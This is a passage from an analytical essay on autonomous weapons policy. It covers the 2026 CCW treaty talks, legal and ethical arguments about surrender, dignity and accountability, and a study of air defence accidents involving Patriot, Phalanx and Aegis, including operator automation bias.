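Human Rights Watch said that these systems deserved further study, but did not ask states to ban them. It said they seemed less dangerous to civilians than other automatic weapons because they stay in one place and destroy munitions. Its main worry was supervision, and it quoted the writer P. W. Singer, who said that a C-RAM operator has only half a second to override the machine and that few operators would challenge its judgement.

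That worry is hard to reconcile with the report's own definition. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the human formally on the loop supervised it so little that they were effectively out of the loop. If Singer was right about the half second, C-RAM would meet that definition, and the ban would seem to cover a gun that Human Rights Watch only wanted to study. Singer's description fits the gun's automatic mode better than the training at Fort Sill, where soldiers approved the engagement beforehand.

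The campaign's position is now much like the ICRC's. It wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. This largely answers the question about C-RAM, which would be legal but regulated. Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained in August that states had still not dealt with autonomous weapons that target people.

### Surrender, wounds and policing

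The ICRC's legal objection is that a machine might attack people whom the law protects, including civilians and soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also mentions the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids fighting with the intention of leaving no survivors. A gun that keeps firing as long as anyone matches its target profile could leave no survivors even if no commander ordered that.

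Russia argues that existing law already deals with the issue. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions and said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI. The delegate also called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On this view a ban would add little, because the law already forbids an army to use a weapon in places where it cannot do so lawfully.

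The reply is right about the law, but it leaves each army to judge its own weapons, mostly in secret. Outsiders could check a ban on a whole type of weapon more easily than thousands of separate decisions about when to switch one on. Governments took this approach in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers under the same UN convention.

Artillery is a better comparison for the states that oppose a ban. A gunner 20 kilometres away can't see raised hands either, and no treaty forbids artillery. But the gunner fires at a place where somebody has recently located the enemy, while an automatic sentry gun fires at whoever arrives later. A robot that returns fire within seconds of a shot is closer to artillery. The argument about surrender is therefore stronger against a sentry gun that stays on for weeks than against a counter-sniper robot, whose bigger problem is firing at the wrong source.

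The ICRC also expects weapons built for war to spread to police and border guards. Human rights law lets these officers use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. An automatic gun can give a warning, but it can't try to arrest someone or wait for help. This is a serious objection to guns along a peacetime border, but a weaker one to a robot that an army uses only in battle. The CCW also mainly governs armed conflict, so a protocol to it might not cover the police.

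Armed groups and criminals could also acquire or modify such weapons. They could do the same with rifles, but targeting software is much easier to copy. Armenia wanted the experts' text to cover transfers and the risk of diversion, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript.

Stop Killer Robots adds that software can reproduce racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people. It argues that engineers can reduce this bias but not eliminate it, and that a ban on targeting people would prevent biased automated killing. The experts' draft of December 2025 asked states only to reduce unintended bias "as much as possible". The argument applies most clearly to a sentry gun that recognises people by camera, which might mistake a crutch for a rifle. A microphone can't detect skin colour or crutches, but a gunshot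 detector would still send more fire into neighbourhoods where residents often shoot for reasons other than attack.

### Killing by sensor match

The dignity argument would apply even to a gun that never made a mistake. In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, and so cannot respect a person's dignity when it decides to kill. A soldier can recognise the target as a person and hesitate, but an automatic gun matches sensor data to a profile and so treats the person as an object.

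Human Rights Watch connects this to the Martens clause, a passage in the law of war dating from 1899. The clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The GGE on LAWS included a version of it in the December 2025 draft. States that consider existing law sufficient can answer that the clause is only for gaps in the law, and that the ordinary rules on attacks already apply here.

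They can also point out that weapons have long killed people whom no one was looking at. A sailor who dies when a torpedo homes in on a ship's noise is also the victim of a sensor match. The ICRC would ban a weapon that detects a soldier on foot but would let one attack a warship, within limits, although hundreds of people may be aboard. This distinction makes good legal sense because a warship is easy to recognise and its status is stable. But it is hard to defend on grounds of dignity, since the sailor's death involves no more human recognition than the soldier's.

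One possible defence is that the machine attacks the ship and does not single out the sailor. Many people see a moral difference between destroying a weapon with someone inside and hunting an individual, and most governments made a similar distinction for mines. But someone who thinks only the number of wrongful deaths matters will not accept the distinction, and testing a gun's accuracy could not settle that disagreement.

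### Who answers for a wrongful death

Suppose that a counter-sniper robot kills a shopkeeper who fired at a looter. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) goes through the people whom a court might blame and finds obstacles in each case:

1. The robot cannot commit a crime because it has no intentions, and punishing it would be pointless.
2. The operator or commander would be guilty of a war crime for deliberately using the robot to kill civilians, but probably not for failing to foresee this death.
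3. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine presupposes that the subordinate committed a crime, and a robot can't.
4. Programmers and manufacturers are too remote from the killing for most criminal charges. In a civil suit, the victim's family might face legal immunities for armed forces and their contractors, and would have to prove what went wrong inside the machine.

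States reply that people remain responsible whatever the weapon does. The draft from the GGE on LAWS stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It also required states to ensure that individuals are accountable and to investigate incidents that may involve violations.

This establishes a principle but doesn't supply the missing element of a crime. A commander who switched the robot on in a busy market might face charges for an indiscriminate attack. If the commander had good reason to believe the area was empty, probably neither the commander nor the engineers would have committed a crime.

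An honest mistake by a soldier can also leave nobody to punish, so part of the gap is older than automatic weapons. The robot might even leave better evidence, if it recorded what its sensors detected. But while a court can ask whether a soldier's mistake was honest, for a robot's mistake it must ask whether several people, in an army and at a company, were each careful enough. The argument is a good reason to require records, investigations and compensation, but a weaker reason for a ban than the one about surrender, because states could close much of the gap by changing their liability laws.

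### What the experts' draft contained

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group worked on what its mandate called "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations (2025)). That wording let delegates discuss rules for a treaty without agreeing to have one.

The December 2025 version adopted part of the ICRC's first ban. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war). It did not ban targeting people, but came close by saying that states "should", among other measures, restrict these weapons to "military objects". Taken literally, that excludes soldiers. The ICRC describes the measure as a restriction to military objectives by nature.

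According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants asked in January 2026 for an explicit ban on targeting people. The July draft contained neither that ban nor the earlier restriction to military objects. The ICRC wrote that the loss of both provisions would significantly undermine the text, but it still urged states to accept the draft as a basis for negotiations.

Defensive guns received no exemption. In a speech published as Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had listed whether to include existing defensive systems as a controversial point. The December draft left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The group later considered a definition by purpose or primary function but did not adopt it, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026. That definition could have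 left out the Phalanx, which mainly shoots down missiles, but the definition by capability appears to include it.

Including the Phalanx would not make it illegal, only subject to the rules for autonomous weapons. A ship's crew already observes most of the limits on use in the December draft, which also asked that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time. Turkey stated for the record that the rules do not preclude autonomous functions for self-protection within limits that a person has authorised, and do not require constant direct human control at every stage.

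The text became weaker in its last week. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Some delegations objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for continuing and warned against further cuts.

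More cuts followed the next day. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. According to a Washington Post investigation, as reported by IANS in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the two countries then forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

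Tan (2026) gives more of the Post's account in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The deleted passages also included a requirement that weapons work predictably and reliably, and a request that states consider ethics. The changes were made in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Xinhua is state-run and has an interest in criticising the United States, but Austria's delegate independently complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes.

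If the requirement to review targets meant that a person must check every target before the weapon fires, the Phalanx could not have used its automatic mode, even against a missile. The United States therefore had a plausible reason to want an exception for fast defensive systems. That doesn't explain why it wanted to remove the demand for reliable weapons, which is also in the Pentagon's own directive. It may have preferred to keep such rules in a policy that it can change alone.

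### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate based on the draft, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

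None of these numbers was decisive, because the convention works by consensus and any party can block a decision. Its members last banned a weapon in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers, though they added rules on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol within one year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A clear majority supported a more modest proposal with a deadline of 2028. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Countries that wanted rules, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, softened their positions in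 the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing.

Russia opposed negotiations of any kind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that it blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to work informally. Russia argued that existing law is enough and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

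The United States opposed a binding treaty and proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates were still looking for a text everyone could accept, and that Russia was stalling. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

The Guardian listed China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, but in September China had asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described very narrowly. Among other features, nobody could stop such a weapon once it had started, and it could develop through learning in ways that people did not expect. Neither a Phalanx nor an ordinary counter-sniper robot would fit that description, so China could support such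 a ban without giving up either.

Reports differ on what kind of agreement France and Germany wanted. Both had joined the 2025 call for negotiations, according to a working paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025). The Guardian put them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Politico reported that France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany backed an "international instrument". Politico's version is more specific and fits better with the 2025 call, which was for "an instrument" and did not require it to be binding.

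*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. Løvold works with Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but the account of the final wording matches news reports.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
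| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

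The conference adopted the last version before dawn on 21 November. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reprints a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcoming a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

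The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one because the experts must now draft an instrument rather than only formulate elements for one. But it doesn't commit states to any prohibition, including one on targeting people, and Russia and the United States can each veto the result.

### What the possible outcomes would mean for the guns

Except where noted, the table is based on the assumption that any voluntary or binding text would resemble the experts' drafts. The robot in the last column returns fire at a sniper without an operator's approval.

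| Outcome | Phalanx | Armed counter-sniper robot |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed text by 2028 | Only existing law and its owner's own rules apply | Lawful if it passes a legal review and each use complies with the law; an American one also needs senior review |
| Voluntary guidelines | Covered, but crews already follow most of them | Permitted, though owners should limit where and how long it operates |
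| Binding protocol without a ban on targeting people | Lawful in automatic mode within set limits | Lawful only where users can anticipate and limit its effects, which would be difficult in a town |
| Binding protocol with the ICRC's additions | May fire automatically at missiles and warships, but not at a converted fishing boat | Banned, unless an operator orders each shot |
| Treaty outside the UN convention with the ICRC's additions | The same limits, but only for states that join | Banned only for states that join |

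The first two outcomes look most likely by 2028, given the positions Russia and the United States took in November. Neither would change much for a ship's gun, and both would leave the decision about a counter-sniper robot to the government that owns it.

Even the ICRC's wording might not clearly cover the robot. A gunshot sets it off, which isn't obviously the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The robot's maker could claim that the target profile represents a rifle, much as Canning argued that a machine may shoot at the weapon and disregard the person using it. The ICRC could answer that someone has to pull the trigger, so the profile of a gunshot does represent a person. That reading is more natural, but a treaty could settle the matter by naming weapons that fire at the source of a shot.

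Løvold thinks states serious about rules will now have to seek them outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after disappointing talks under the convention. A separate treaty could include the full ban on targeting people because its supporters would not need Russian or American consent. But the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined the mine or cluster munition treaties, and several of Russia's neighbours began leaving the mine treaty in 2025 because they feared an attack. A country that expected an invasion and had too few soldiers to guard its border might find a ban on automatic fire at people similarly hard to keep.

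## Whether a supervising operator controls the weapon

All three views rely partly on a person watching the weapon. The Pentagon exempts a defensive gun from senior review only if an operator supervises it, Arkin wanted someone able to override his robots, and the ICRC asks for people who can switch a weapon off in time.

For more than 40 years, air defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire without a human command. Their accidents suggest that a supervisor often can't tell a good shot from a bad one in the time available. But people who order each shot themselves have made similar mistakes, so requiring a human command is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

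### From controlling a weapon to monitoring it

Bode and Watts studied supervision by cataloguing 28 air defence systems and examining accidents in detail. The catalogue covers 11 close-in weapons, 11 longer-range systems and six defences against ballistic missiles. The accidents were the shooting down of three airliners and two cases in 2003 in which American Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft.

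They found that as designers automated more of the work, operators gradually moved from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it, through one software update after another. In automatic mode, several close-in systems reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target. One of them, the Dutch Goalkeeper, can rank up to four targets for engagement at once, according to Watts and Bode. An operator checking all four in six seconds would have 1.5 seconds for each.

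Bode and Watts conclude that a person controls a weapon in a meaningful sense only under three conditions:

1. The operator understands how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses.
2. The operator understands the situation around the weapon.
3. The operator can scrutinise the machine's choice and does not simply trust it, which usually requires information from another source.

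The operator must also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts argue that crews of existing air defences sometimes meet none of the three conditions, and that human control is then "meaningless".

Bode and Watts selected well-known failures, so their cases can show how supervision breaks down but not how often. In the airliner cases, a person probably fired the weapon. An Iranian crew killed 176 people in January 2020 when it shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. Iran said the crew had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach its superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the weapon was in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to match the profile programmed into the computer.

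In eastern Ukraine in 2014, a Buk missile launcher shot down a Malaysian airliner with 298 people aboard. It is unknown whether the launcher was in automatic mode, but it was operating without its usual radar and command vehicles, so the crew probably had little idea what it was shooting at. These cases support the three conditions well. They are weaker evidence against automatic fire in particular, because a crew without time or information is likely to make mistakes in either mode.

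### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile battery defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. The crew can abort a missile in flight.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war, but the Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft and more ambiguous tracks. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on early studies that advised against using automatic mode for ordinary air threats. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

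In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to official figures, the Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the true figure below 9 percent. According to Hawley, the Army nevertheless left the war "very full of itself" about the Patriot. It then reduced training and let less experienced soldiers operate the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the likely results, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

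The first accident happened early on 23 March 2003, local time, when a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol heading straight for them, checked for a friend-or-foe reply and received none. They had about a minute to decide, and launched in self-defence.

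Several faults had combined. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq had only a few kinds. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew. The battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers knew little about what else was flying nearby. The inquiry also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a cause, meaning that the battery lacked its normal links to headquarters, not that the Patriot fired by itself.

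The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft was changing its path. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". A human had a minute to think before approving this shot, yet the approval provided almost no check on the computer's mistaken classification.

Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the second accident. Radar interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic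 mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18 in the area, and the pilot died.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and that the board judged with hindsight. The officer was formally supervising the weapon, but either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An order that sounded like an instruction to prepare was in effect an order to fire. The Army's improvised safeguard had made the system harder to understand, and this is the clearest case of a supervisor who failed the first of Bode and Watts's conditions.

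### Phalanx accidents and the South African Oerlikon

The Phalanx has also hit unintended targets, for different reasons. In the October 1989 exercise, the gun on USS *El Paso* fired again at a falling drone it had already hit. Its rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The second burst appears to have been automatic fire at an object that still passed the gun's tests for a target, though this is inferred from how the gun behaved.

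The case of USS *Jarrett* is better documented. Watts and Bode place the frigate's malfunction during an Iraqi missile attack on 25 February 1991. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* gives a more detailed account, in which the gun did not fire during the attack because the missile was out of range. Later that day, another ship's crew warned of a second missile after seeing smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, and the *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds reportedly hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt.

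Both accidents involved objects that a person would probably have recognised as harmless, given enough time. In both, firing was also dangerous because of what lay beyond the target. The gun's tests apply only to the approaching object, so they don't protect a friendly ship in the line of fire unless the crew has blocked the gun from firing in that sector.

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for gunnery practice. Both airmen ejected safely. Officials first suspected a mechanical failure in the Phalanx but later found human error, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The gunnery officer had reportedly given the order to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's range. The gun was under manual control, although the incident often appears in lists of automatic-fire accidents.

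A third kind of accident involves no choice of target. In 1994 a Phalanx fired two rounds while its ship, USS *Lake Erie*, was tied up at Pearl Harbor. Sailors were testing the firing circuit and had not noticed that the rounds were still in the gun.

The deadliest accident of this kind happened on 12 October 2007 at South Africa's Lohatla training ground, when an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung toward the neighbouring guns during an exercise and fired a burst that killed nine soldiers. The military inquiry reportedly blamed an undetected mechanical failure, a sheared pin in the gear that turned the gun, though some headlines described a robot cannon running amok. If the inquiry was right, the computer did not select the soldiers as targets, and the accident is evidence about maintenance and safety on firing ranges. An operator watching a screen could hardly have stopped the burst, which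 lasted less than a second.

### Iran Air Flight 655

In the opposite case, people had several minutes to decide and gave the order themselves. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the Navy had given captains more freedom to fire after the attack on USS *Stark* the year before. According to Bode and Watts, the decision to fire came four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar.

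During those minutes, the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing and the ship's combat system, Aegis, displayed its altitude correctly. One source of confusion was that Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this, and the officer responsible for air defence did not check the altitude on the display. In a later passage, Bode and Watts wrongly describe the airliner as descending.

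The frigate USS *Sides* was nearby and had the same radar data, but its captain did not fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. People using the same data therefore made both the right and the wrong decision. The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably been a significant factor.

Bode and Watts attribute the accident mainly to the complexity of working with such a machine. That is a fair explanation of the confusion over track numbers, since designers could have prevented it. But the accident also counts against the view that a human order is enough. It does not show that automatic fire would have been safer, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to the crew.

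Newer equipment has not ended this kind of confusion. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, shooting down one and sending a missile one or two plane lengths behind another, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators found that the data link that shares aircraft positions had repeatedly dropped out and that friend-or-foe displays were out of date or missing.

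The table sorts the main accidents by how the weapon came to fire, and adds what people could have done to prevent each one.

| Accident | How the weapon came to fire | What people could have done | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *El Paso*, 1989 | Apparently automatic fire at a falling drone | Keep other ships out of the line of fire, or stop the gun after the first hit | 1 |
| USS *Jarrett*, 1991 | Automatic fire at chaff | Block the sector toward the *Missouri*, or leave automatic mode before the chaff went up | 0 |
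| Patriot and F-18, 2003 | Automatic fire at a false track | Leave automatic mode before making launchers ready, or abort the missile | 1 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Human order based on a misread display | Check the altitude again | 290 |
| *Yugiri*, 1996 | Human order given too early | Wait for the aircraft to get clear | 0 |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Human launch at a target the computer had misclassified | Wait for the path to change, or ask a better-connected unit | 2 |
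| Oerlikon, 2007 | Reported mechanical failure | Inspect the gun, or fit a stop that limited its swing | 9 |

In these cases, automatic fire killed two people and fire ordered by humans killed 292. These totals don't show that automatic fire is safer, because the airliner accounts for nearly all of the difference, and a long-range missile that destroys an airliner will kill far more people than a short-range gun that hits a ship's bridge. The human role varied too much across the accidents for "human error" or "machine error" to explain them as a group.

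### Why operators defer to the machine

A general who wrote to Hawley's laboratory after the 2003 accidents described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are bad at watching closely for something that almost never happens. Vigilance is tiring, and long stretches without a fault make checking seem unnecessary. Operators who rarely control the weapon themselves also lose the skill they would need to take over. When something goes wrong, they spend the first part of the minute working out what is happening.

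Automation bias, the habit of accepting what a computer suggests, makes this worse. Hawley found that the Army had encouraged it through training that consisted largely of rote drills. Crews learned to treat the system as reliable but not when it was likely to be wrong. Engineers knew before 2003 that the Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but according to Bode and Watts, the Army kept promising a software fix and did not explain the weakness to operators.

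Deferring to the machine can also be reasonable. Suppose a system reports 1,000 attacks, of which 990 are real, and an operator with a few seconds to look judges each report correctly 90 percent of the time. Acting on every objection from the operator would prevent 9 of the 10 mistaken shots, but it would also let 99 of the 990 real attacks through. Unless a mistaken shot is at least 11 times as harmful as a missed attack, the operator does better by accepting every report.

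An operator who works this out and approves everything is no longer a check on the weapon. Telling crews to be more sceptical would not solve this, because their objections would mostly be wrong. Better information helps, such as a good camera or a reliable link to air traffic control, neither of which the crew that shot down the Tornado had. If such information let the operator judge 99.9 percent of reports correctly, about ten objections would be correct for every wrong one.

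An operator can also trust a machine too little. Hawley describes crews who supervise so closely that they prevent the system from responding to a large attack. The right amount of trust depends on the situation, and crews can learn it only from experience with both good and bad classifications. The Army makes that difficult by moving soldiers out of these jobs after a short time.

American rules have done little to define what an operator must contribute. Hawley writes that air defences have long had to be under "positive human control", but that nobody clearly defined the phrase. In practice, officials considered "a warm body" at the controls enough. Bode and Watts trace the requirement to a 1987 law and apply it to the Patriot. The wording Hawley quotes covers only strategic defences against ballistic missiles in the early part of their flight, so the law probably never applied to Patriot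 crews.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much an operator contributes to what a weapon does. It uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty in information theory. If a weapon fires with probability *q* and otherwise holds its fire, the entropy of the outcome in bits is

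*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

It is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. Let *Z* be the outcome and *Y* everything the machine measures and recommends. The operator's share of responsibility is then

share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows *Y*. If the machine's output is enough to predict every shot, nothing remains and the operator's share is zero. If the output is no help in predicting the shots, the share is 100 percent.

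Suppose a machine labels half of all objects as threats and half as harmless. The operator has the final say and overrules 10 percent of each kind of label. The weapon still fires at half of the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the label can predict the outcome correctly nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The operator's share is therefore 47 percent.

| Labels the operator overrules | Operator's share |
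|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

The model measures how much a person changes the outcome, not whether the change improves it. An operator who overruled half of the labels, even at random, would get the highest possible score, and the captain of the *Vincennes* would probably have scored highly too.

Douer and Meyer rule out an operator who decides by tossing a coin. They assume an ideal operator, who knows how accurate the machine is, has separate information about each target and combines the two perfectly. They then vary how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as good at this as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, and if it is three times as good, the share is close to zero. This happens even though the operator can override every decision, because a rational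 operator would seldom want to.

Operators overrule the machine more often when they disagree with its designers about how bad different mistakes are. For example, an operator who cares much more than the designers did about sparing civilians will overrule even a very accurate machine more often. Human supervision could therefore still matter after machines become better at recognising targets, if its purpose is to apply values that the designers did not build in.

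In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator is in the loop or on it, since the same person makes the same choice with the same information. That result depends on the model leaving out time. When the operator has only a few seconds to act and freezes, the difference between Sharkey's levels 3 and 4 matters a great deal. The model also probably overstates the share of real crews. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado knew very little about the aircraft beyond what came from the system that had misclassified it.

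Douer and Meyer warn that keeping a person in the loop only as a formality can expose that person to blame for outcomes they barely influenced. The proposed reprimand after the F-18 accident fits this warning only partly. The officer's order triggered the launch, so it greatly affected the outcome, but not in the way the officer intended. Measuring influence does not show whether an outcome came from a deliberate choice or a misunderstanding.

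### The case that supervision is good enough

Defenders of these weapons can point out that serious accidents have been rare. The Phalanx has been in service since 1980, and navies have bought hundreds. Its known accidents killed two people, the officer on the *Iwo Jima* and a civilian instructor on USS *Antrim*. The instructor died in 1983, when the gun hit a drone and debris bounced off the sea and struck the ship. The two missiles that hit the *Stark* while its Phalanx was idle killed 37 people.

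Part of the explanation is that navies use the gun in narrow settings, and captains can keep it in manual mode when friendly aircraft are nearby, as the *Stark*'s captain did. Supervision here mostly means deciding when to switch on automatic mode. A captain can make that decision slowly and with good information, so it may satisfy Bode and Watts's three conditions even if nobody could satisfy them in the last five seconds of a missile's flight.

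Bode and Watts reject limits set beforehand as a substitute for control over specific attacks, because such limits can fail. For example, the *Jarrett*'s crew had a sensible reason to choose automatic mode, and the gun still hit a friendly ship. But Bode and Watts don't show that a person approving each shot would have done better against real missiles, which is the comparison that matters to a ship's crew.

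Armed forces have also learned from accidents. After the *Vincennes* incident, the Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. The Phalanx now has cameras that let operators see what the radar has found. After 2003 the Army increased oversight of Patriot engagements, added cases like the two accidents to its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classification.

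These changes had limits. After the F-18 accident, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission for every shot, and the rule was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley notes that such missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so the rule prevented friendly fire partly by taking the Patriot out of action. He also reports that crews in operational tests still made the same kinds of mistakes when events didn't follow the script.

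Even so, Hawley thinks highly automated defences are clearly necessary against a large ballistic missile attack, because operators could not keep up if they had to approve each engagement. He asks crews to accept that the system can be wrong and to train on difficult cases until they are experts. He also asks engineers to test how people use a system while they can still change its design. This is a demanding version of the defenders' position. It also partly answers Hepworth and colleagues, who want commanders to treat machines somewhat as they treat subordinates. In the Australian doctrine they describe, trust depends on competence at the assigned task, but the Army had trusted the Patriot in crowded airspace because of its supposed success at a different task, shooting down Scuds.

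The Patriot's record in 2003 can support either side. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate that the Army called unacceptable. If the other nine were real missiles, then *p*, the chance that a target was really an attack, was 82 percent. By the inequality used earlier, firing at once would be the better policy if stopping a missile prevented more than two ninths of the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. A missile that hits a crowded barracks could easily do that much harm. But the 82 percent is an average across missiles falling steeply from high altitude, which are fairly distinctive, and objects that fly like aircraft. A commander could allow automatic fire against the first and forbid it against the second.

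### What the public record leaves out

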